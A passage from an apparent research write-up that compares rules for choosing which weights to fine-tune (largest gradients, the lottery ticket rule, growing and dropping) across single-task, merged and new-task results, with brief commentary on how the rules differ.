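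| Largest gradients | 76.6 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Largest changes (the lottery ticket rule) | 77.3 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| Growing and dropping | 76.2 | 46.2 | 43.4 |

The lottery ticket rule was second best for a single task, fourth after merging, and clearly the worst on new tasks. Growing and dropping did worst on the merged training tasks, although this tested only its selection rule, not the complete method from Ansell's group. The rules may differ in how much the weights they choose for different tasks overlap, which testing one task at a time can't reveal.
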